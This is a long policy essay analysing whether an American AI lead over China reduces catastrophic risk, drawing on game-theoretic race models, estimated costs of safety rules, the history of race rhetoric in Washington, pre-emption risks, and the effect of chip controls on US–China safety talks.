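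When rivals are very hostile, a moderate gap between them may be the most dangerous. Rivals who are tied each have a fair chance of winning without being reckless, and one that is hopelessly behind has little to gain from taking risks. China in 2026 seems to fit this dangerous case, because its best public models are several months behind American ones and relations between the two countries are poor.

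Anthropic could reply that this is a reason to widen the gap until gambling becomes pointless. Its critics could reply that export controls might keep China behind for years but still close enough to gamble. Nobody knows how long a lead would make a Chinese government give up, and even two years may not be enough if that government expects to lose its independence.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a similar result six days before Anthropic published its May paper. In their model, two states each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, they tend to race because each fears that the other will get there first. When the gap is wide, the leader may feel secure enough to pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

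Anthropic wants the leader to pause, and its critics fear that the laggard will race. But Roussel and his colleagues also found that both states will pause if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough. A mutual pause becomes easier when winning matters less. Their model allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing the race, whereas in the 2013 model a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster. Their hopeful conclusion isn't surprising, since two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that affiliation.

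*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if a country would suffer equally whoever caused a catastrophe, fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to wait and let a rival go first. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a state believes its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

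Limited experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a game in which an unsafe option offered faster progress. Those who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is very different from a decision by the Chinese government or a company's board, but the result suggests that an American lead could make America more cautious and China less so.

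How much the size of the lead matters depends on how much harm a laggard can do. The 2013 model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more. Chinese open-weight models are months behind but already work well enough for some cyberattacks, so American caution would give only partial protection.

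### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

The leader in the 2013 model uses its whole advantage for safety because the model gives it no other use for that advantage. A real company can use extra time to build a stronger model or win more customers, and a government may want a larger military advantage. In Anthropic's better scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. American laboratories could slow down and still extend their lead, but only if China slowed even more. Otherwise, a growing lead means that the leader is holding its advantage in reserve or using it to move faster.

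*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when a leader would choose to slow down. Its model has two firms that can race, pause or move at any speed in between. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only once the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

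How the firms behave depends on how dangerous it is to race, how fast safety improves, and how much a firm gains from its own progress or loses from its rival's. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, it is in each firm's interest to slow down rather than race permanently. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

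If safety isn't too far behind, a leader that expects its rival to cooperate may pause and let the rival catch up, after which both move at the pace of safety research. If safety is far behind, waiting would sacrifice too much growth, so the leader keeps racing to preserve its lead. The leader is therefore less likely to pause when safety is further behind, which is the opposite of what one would want.

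Whether the rival would respond also matters. In one example, the rival races whatever happens. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the rival draws level and then racing. That small difference is enough to make a selfish leader race.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, as Anthropic says it does. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm that can work in secret for several months can build a lead before its rival responds. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track what firms are building internally.

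### The race among American laboratories

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A lead over China directly affects only the superpower race. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, a few laboratories, all American, share the frontier.

In the 2013 model, Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best. If both teams are American, extending the lead over China from six months to 24 does not change Δ, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model to defend such a lead.

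The model gives every team the same enmity, but American companies presumably hate losing to one another less than Beijing would hate losing to Washington. If the model is extended to let enmity vary, the leader has to avoid tempting any of its rivals, so its safety can't exceed the smallest value of Δ/*e* among them.

Suppose, using the same five-year conversion, that an American rival is three months behind (Δ = 0.05) with an enmity of 0.1, and China is six months behind (Δ = 0.1) with an enmity of 0.8. China then limits the leader's safety to 0.125. Pushing China back to 24 months behind raises the leader's safety to 0.5. Pushing it back further has no effect, because the American rival now sets the limit. But if the American rival's enmity is 0.4, that rival already limits safety to 0.125, and a longer lead over China doesn't raise it.

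Anthropic's case therefore depends on how willing American companies are to fall behind one another, or on a law that makes them slow down together, as in Amodei's 2025 plan.

The number of competitors also matters. In the 2013 model, going from two teams to five halves the average gap between the top two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

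This work supports an argument that Anthropic didn't make in May: chip controls could reduce the risk by forcing Chinese laboratories out of contention, which would leave fewer racers. But the same model gives a reason for caution about cutting a competitor's resources without driving it out. Giving firms more resources reduces the risk in a small field, because they can pursue both speed and safety, but increases it in a crowded one. The model's firms are all alike, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of controls on one country, but a laboratory short of chips could easily cut back on safety first.

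*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the domestic race, with no Chinese competitor. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

A laboratory that slows down lowers the risk for everyone, but it alone becomes less likely to win the market. With *N* laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories and Gan's other assumptions, the threshold is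 about 8.3 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent under a rule that binds all three.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

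The row for a 12-month delay gives a rough idea of how much a lead could reduce the risk. A country 12 months ahead could adopt that rule and, if nothing else changed, its rival would only just catch up. The chance of catastrophe would fall by 28 percentage points, about two-fifths of the reduction from the best common rule. That is a large benefit, but to get it the country would have to use its entire lead and apply the rule to every laboratory within its borders.

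The comparisons between arrangements are more useful than the percentages, which aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also tried 25 per cent, which the best common rule reduced to about 4 per cent. He set the strength of competition so that the three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. He therefore assumed that they race hard, and the results aren't evidence that they do. The model also leaves out the money they earn from customers during the race, which gives real companies some reason to use their chips for something other than research.

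One careful company has limited influence in this model. If one laboratory slows to the best common pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. Either result is a reason for Anthropic to ask for rules that bind its competitors.

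On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, teams to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Gan expects such an agreement to reduce risk without slowing the race. When he raised the share of computing power that every laboratory devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they put the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when a common rule also limited their speed.

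### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. He considered the main bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

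Alexander estimated the cost of testing AI models from the budgets of two nonprofits that do it. He put METR's at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research's at about $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He thought training a model such as GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for rules that safety advocates might want next, such as independent audits and checks on where chips are.

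Alexander estimated that America has a tenfold advantage in compute, worth a lead of one to two years. Adding 2 per cent to the cost of training would reduce that advantage to about 9.8-fold. If his estimate is right, this would shorten the lead by three to six days.

| Increase in training costs | Lead lost, if tenfold compute is worth 12 months | Lead lost, if it is worth 24 months |
|---|---|---|
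| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Ten separate increases of 10% | 5 months | 10 months |

Alexander himself raised the larger cost estimates, as ones a sceptic might fear. Even a 10 per cent increase in costs would use up only a few weeks of America's lead. He compared this loss with the effect of chip sales, using the Institute for Progress's projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and allowing large legal sales would reduce it to about twice. Someone who opposes safety rules because of China but supports selling it advanced chips is therefore worrying about the smaller loss.

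He also thought some safety rules might lengthen the lead. Rules against stealing model weights protect the weights from Chinese spies, and devices that report a chip's location would make smuggling harder.

His estimate covers testing and reporting rules, which don't require anyone to stop. If a test found that a model was dangerous, the developer might have to spend six months fixing it, however little the test cost. In Amodei's 2025 plan, that would be a quarter of a two-year lead. By September 2026, Amodei was prepared to accept a longer slowdown, as long as it didn't exceed the lead.

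America could thus have adopted the rules that Alexander studied and stayed ahead of China with the lead of several months it already had in May 2026. A lead of 12 to 24 months matters for safety only if laboratories have to delay powerful models for months at a time. Anthropic would strengthen its case for such a lead by saying which delays it wants the extra time for and who would enforce them.

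## Does talk of a race make the race worse?

Talk of an AI race can make the race worse, and American politicians have already used such talk to resist safety measures. There is much less evidence that it has made China develop AI faster. The most serious danger is that Chinese leaders come to believe America is about to gain a permanent advantage, and attack to prevent it. For now, they don't seem to think of AI as a source of permanent advantage.

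### How a warning could come true

Suppose an American company warns that Chinese laboratories are close behind. Officials in Washington start to see safety rules as a handicap, so they drop the rules and tighten restrictions on China. Beijing takes this as hostile and puts more money into AI. The company points to the new Chinese spending as proof that it was right, Chinese officials point to the American restrictions, and both sides speed up again. In this way, a warning that began as an honest mistake could later come true.

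Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early scholarly version of this worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including weaker safety work and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. But they accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China announcing ambitious goals for AI leadership. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the perception of a race was more dangerous to each country than falling behind, because it would push all of them to deploy unsafe systems.

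In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence, and through it to lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this with approval and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

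Scholars of international relations call this problem a security dilemma. One state arms to defend itself. Its rival can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look like offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

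AI fits the first of Jervis's conditions well, since a model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. Governments also can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals may disagree widely about who is stronger. Export controls can also look defensive or offensive. Anthropic presents them as a defence against Chinese military dominance, while a Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to hold back the whole economy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect", in which each new measure provokes a stronger one.

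However, a security dilemma arises only between states that would both settle for being safe. If one wants to dominate the other, reassurance won't remove the conflict, and restraint might encourage an attack. So the argument depends partly on what the Chinese government wants. Much of Anthropic's evidence concerns repression inside China, but a government can be brutal at home without planning to attack other countries. China's policy toward Taiwan is better evidence of aggressive aims. According to Lawfare, Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade the island by 2027. That doesn't show that China wants to dominate the United States, but it makes the rivalry harder to blame on misunderstanding alone.

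### How race talk spread in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in the spring of 2026, traces the idea of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that the country aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies and their allies soon began to cite China when they wanted something from the government.

| Year | Who | The warning | What they wanted |
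|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese companies | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | America wasn't prepared for China's plans | More military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
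| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan for winning |
| 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions of China in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules, among other things |

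Some of these people got the policies they called for. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022, a year after Schmidt's commission had recommended tighter controls, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, was one of a small group of officials and researchers behind them. Transformer also names Dario Amodei as a key promoter of the ideas that justified the controls.

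Race talk and policy often coincided in this history, but that doesn't show that the talk caused the policy. China had announced a plan to lead in AI, and American officials could read it without help from lobbyists. They could also recognize a bad argument, as when one who dealt with Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The two administrations also used the idea of a race with China to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials cited it as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible, and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. If the idea can support both policies, it probably didn't determine either. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can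 get it done", and people do seem to have used the race more to get what they already wanted than to decide on a policy.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and also funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. If these ties affected the article at all, they more likely softened its criticism of Anthropic than sharpened it.

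### Trump's postponed order

The clearest example of race talk affecting a safety measure came a week after Anthropic published the May paper. On 21 May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing, up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg contacted Trump to object, and that he postponed the signing. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that.

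Twelve days later, Trump signed an order after all. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that testing would still be voluntary but would last no more than 30 days, and that it was unclear how much else had changed. Lennett (2026) called the two versions nearly identical in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The objectors had therefore delayed the policy by less than two weeks and may have removed up to 60 days of testing for each model. That reduction would matter for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but the objectors' overall effect was much smaller than the postponement first suggested.

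Nothing in these reports suggests that the May paper influenced Trump, and Anthropic was on the other side of this argument. But the episode fits poorly with Anthropic's theory that a lead makes governments more willing to regulate. Trump thought America was already ahead, and he gave that as a reason for not risking a delay. Anthropic could answer that a 90-day delay seems large when the lead is only several months, but would seem small if the lead were two years. That may be true of a president willing to use some of the lead to allow a delay, but Trump spoke of protecting it.

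### When a lead looks permanent

Race talk could do much more harm by provoking China than by weakening safety rules. In March 2025, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, considered what Beijing might do if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. As Bauschard summarises the report, Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the United States gained a lasting advantage. He adds that an overwhelming American lead might look to China "like a closing window".

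Anthropic described a similar window from the American side when it announced the May paper, writing that there was "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". If both governments think time is running out, each has a reason to act before it understands what the other is doing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued more generally that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might begin by spying and hacking into training runs, then attack data centres if that failed. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hoped the threat would deter everyone from trying. Two of them had helped to spread race talk in Washington, and Wang had placed his newspaper advertisement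 about winning the AI war less than two months earlier.

A simple calculation shows what would make an attack tempting. Let *q* be the probability, in the eyes of Chinese leaders, that America will gain permanent dominance if they do nothing, and *L* how bad they think that would be. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile to them only if

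*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *s* is one half, they would attack once they thought American dominance was more than 40 per cent likely. If they thought dominance would be half as bad, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent.

Talk of a race can increase *q* by persuading Chinese leaders that AI offers permanent dominance, and *L* by suggesting that America would use it against them. On this account, a lead of 12 to 24 months that later closes is not very threatening, but a lead that America can "lock in", a possibility Anthropic raises in the May paper, is much more so. Anthropic's assurance that its quarrel is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people, wouldn't reduce *L* much, because Party leaders would decide whether to attack.

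There are good reasons to think an attack is unlikely. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps *q* low. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every measure that protects a country's nuclear weapons, so a government that fell behind might still defend itself. Cyberattacks might not be able to stop an AI programme, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and others, sets out most of these doubts but argues that a government might still take the risk, as America risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, especially if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

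False fears could also be dangerous. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were about to become useless might be quicker to fire them in a crisis. It might also let AI make some launch decisions to make sure it could retaliate. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated such decisions, is a precedent.

Taiwan is the most likely place for a conflict, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race set in 2026. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The announcement was the moderator's judgement, so it shows only that someone who designs such exercises finds a link between the export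 ban and an invasion plausible.

China claimed Taiwan long before AI chips existed. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, argues that Beijing has historical and geopolitical reasons for wanting the island, and that nobody can seize a chip factory by force. But an invader might only want to stop production. Export controls already deny China most of TSMC's best AI chips, so a shutdown would probably hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones, and tighter controls would reduce China's losses further.

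Americans are thinking about pre-emption too. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* recommended that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advised preparing to steal the technology if China developed it first. Planning for emergencies is normal, but a Chinese official who read these recommendations could easily decide to prepare for an American attack.

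*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the danger by showing its rivals that it wouldn't trample them even if it had the power to, which would lower *L* in the calculation above. Rivals might only need to trust America enough to make war look like the worse choice. But a promise made before the United States gains overwhelming power may not bind anyone afterwards.

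### The case for speaking openly

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the race would exist whatever the company said. China set its goal of AI leadership in 2017, and Vladimir Putin said the same year that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". American export controls were more than three years old when the May paper came out. Zhang (2026) describes both governments "laying down markers" in the weeks before the Beijing summit. On 30 April, for example, American regulators tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested sharply.

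On this view, Beijing reacts to what America does. Chinese leaders learn far more from export controls, new data centres and models like Mythos Preview than they could from a policy paper. If Anthropic had kept quiet, they would have seen nearly the same evidence and drawn the same conclusions. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* sets out a common, stronger claim that China would race whatever America did, so America should race and not bother with diplomacy. Anthropic doesn't go that far, since it supports safety talks.

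Defenders can also argue that a clear lead would make the race less intense than near-parity would. The race models partly support this, although in some of them the side that is behind gambles. A similar disagreement appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House published with the RAND think tank. In it, Sarah Kreps argued that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage argued that unrestrained competition risks disaster. If the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one, getting through it quickly makes some sense.

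But a growing lead may be most provocative just before it becomes secure. An opponent that can't catch up or strike back may give up, but one that can still act, and expects to lose that ability, has a reason to act now. In Anthropic's better scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so the calming effect of a secure lead might come only after the most dangerous period. Near-parity has other dangers, but it gives neither side this reason to attack.

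The reply is stronger against people who think silence would have stopped the race than against people who object to how Anthropic makes its case. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman distinguish a general technological advantage over China, which most American politicians want, from a race to superintelligence, which they think would be self-defeating. A company could argue for chip controls as a way to keep the general advantage without suggesting that America might secure its lead for good. Anthropic might answer that it believes AI could soon improve itself and that hiding this belief would be dishonest. The belief is also a large part of Anthropic's warning about safety, so the company can't easily leave it out.

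### What does Beijing believe about AGI?

Most of the public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders don't believe, at least not firmly, that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world. American talk of a race might therefore persuade them. If they already believed it, they would learn little from Anthropic's warning.

China's main plan for using AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and coping with an ageing population, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also hasn't pooled the country's scarce chips in a single project, as a serious national effort to build AGI would probably require.

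In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers weren't convinced AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably insufficient. Some leading Chinese scientists think true AGI will need a body so that it can learn by interacting with the physical world, but the dominant view in Silicon Valley is different. Companies there expect to reach AGI mainly by training larger models with more chips.

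The evidence is mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that China and America almost certainly both see leadership in the race to AGI as important. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, a think tank linked to Eric Schmidt, even described China as better organised than America to pursue AGI. CNAS's more recent study, probably the best guide, found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but wasn't the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. The Chinese government could also have unpublished plans.

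This evidence causes problems for both sides. If China isn't racing to AGI, Americans who say it is are wrong, and their policies may provoke a race. But Americans have been talking about an AI race since 2017. If such talk easily made China race, nine years should have been enough to produce a Chinese national AGI project. The argument that race talk is self-fulfilling therefore works better as a warning about the future than as an account of what has happened.

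There is one piece of direct evidence that words have mattered inside China, though it is only an anecdote. In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant told a meeting that this opening made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is an example of the security dilemma, although the words came from a government, not a company.

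It will be hard to separate the effect of talk about a race from other causes. The United States imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Any rise in Chinese effort after that could be a response to the controls, to ChatGPT or to the talk about both. The best evidence that an American policy made China work harder concerns the controls. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. If AGI keeps rising among Beijing's priorities, the most likely cause is that the models keep getting better.

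### The missile gap

The best-known case of a race based on a false estimate is from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians and some intelligence officials warned that it would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign for president. In 1961, satellite photographs helped American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government continued its build-up anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

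This fits the view of the historian Lawrence Freedman, a contributor to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real strategic need can. The supposed rival can also feed the exaggeration, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

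Altman's claim about a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project closely resembles the missile gap. The May paper is different, because Anthropic says that America is ahead and warns that it could lose its lead. Independent estimates also put America ahead. The closer parallel to Anthropic's position is the period after the missile gap had disappeared, when America's nuclear lead may have helped both to cause the Cuban missile crisis and to end it. In October 1961, the American government announced that it had far more nuclear power than the Soviet Union. A year later, Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness. He withdrew them when Kennedy confronted him, which some people attribute to America's superiority.

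Better information corrected the missile estimate within about four years. Satellites can photograph launchers and data centres, but they can't show how capable an unreleased AI model is, so a false belief about who is ahead in AI could last longer.

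## Does holding China back help or hurt cooperation on AI safety?

The United States tightened its chip controls in 2026 while opening safety talks with China, so holding China back hasn't prevented cooperation. The two governments created an AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. American officials say the two sides also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. A joint slowdown would require far more trust, and chip controls could remove one way of checking that China was keeping to it.

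### Would a bigger lead bring Beijing to the table?

In the May paper, Anthropic describes a democratic lead as a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but it doesn't explain how the lead would produce those terms. The most plausible explanation is that a government gives up less by accepting limits if it has little hope of winning without them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar point after the September summit. He said America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

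Critics think that using tighter chip controls to create an American lead would undermine safety talks with China. Jeffrey Ding made this argument in ChinAI, though he welcomed Anthropic's interest in the talks. A country that can't buy chips has reason to see a proposed slowdown as one more restriction. A joint slowdown also tends to preserve whatever gap exists when it begins, so a bigger American lead makes it a worse deal for China.

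A simple calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose Chinese leaders put a value of *w* on continuing to race, *a* on a joint slowdown that America honours, and *d* on one that America secretly breaks. If *t* is the chance they give America of keeping its word, signing looks better than racing when

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *d* > *w*, which simplifies to *t* > (*w* − *d*)/(*a* − *d*).

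The values below are only for illustration.

| Situation | *w* | *a* | *d* | Trust China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small American lead | 40 | 60 | 10 | 60% |
| Large lead, which makes racing less attractive | 30 | 60 | 10 | 40% |
| Large lead, which also makes a slowdown less attractive | 30 | 45 | 10 | 57% |
| Large lead, with benefits for China if it signs | 30 | 65 | 10 | 36% |

If a large American lead only makes racing less attractive to China, China needs much less trust to sign a slowdown agreement, as Anthropic's argument implies. But if the lead also makes the slowdown a worse deal for China, it needs almost as much trust as it would without the lead. The controls might also reduce trust, which could make China less willing to sign than before.

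America could make up for this by offering China something in return, such as chips. Controls give Washington leverage only if it would relax them in exchange for China accepting limits. Anthropic doesn't propose such a deal in the May paper. In November, President Trump suggested that America might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But he seems to have been talking about trade, not a reward for safety commitments.

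A large lead could also make America less interested in a deal. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States led the world in "superintelligence", his preferred term for AI, and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Anthropic's argument requires the American government to remain worried enough to limit itself even when it is far enough ahead to put pressure on China.

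*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, argued that negotiators should separate AI safety from economic competition because existential risks shouldn't be used for bargaining. This would protect the talks from trade disputes, but it would also stop Washington from offering chips in exchange for concessions.

Beijing's response to Anthropic's Mythos model is some evidence of how it reacts to an American lead. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Chinese officials feared that Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon, and they resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, said the officials wanted a "win-win" tone at the AI talks. They were also drafting sanctions and other countermeasures in case Washington acted first.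 Mythos may therefore have made Beijing more eager to talk and more prepared to retaliate, though Xi would have wanted a friendly mood for his visit anyway.

Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that Chinese commentators saw Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign of American weakness, driven by fear that China was gaining the upper hand. If each government sees an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, each has a reason not to offer talks until it is ahead.

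### Chinese state media and the charge of containment

In the longer of two articles on the May paper, staff reporters at Science and Technology Daily complained that Anthropic had called for tougher measures against China instead of dialogue and cooperation. They spent most of the article arguing that the company wanted to make Chinese firms look dependent on American technology, use political power against its competitors and win customers abroad. They didn't say whether chip controls would rule out a safety agreement, or what kind of agreement China might accept.

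China Daily, an official English-language newspaper, was just as suspicious of Dario Amodei's September essay. It called the essay, and Sam Altman's and Elon Musk's support for it, "a coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI. It compared the companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But China Daily also argued that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes shared risks harder to manage, and it recommended practical engagement through the planned safety dialogue. The Global Times was more hostile, calling the same essay a "Cold War playbook".

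A Chinese government spokesperson similarly dismissed Amodei's proposal as unfair and described the call for safety rules as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

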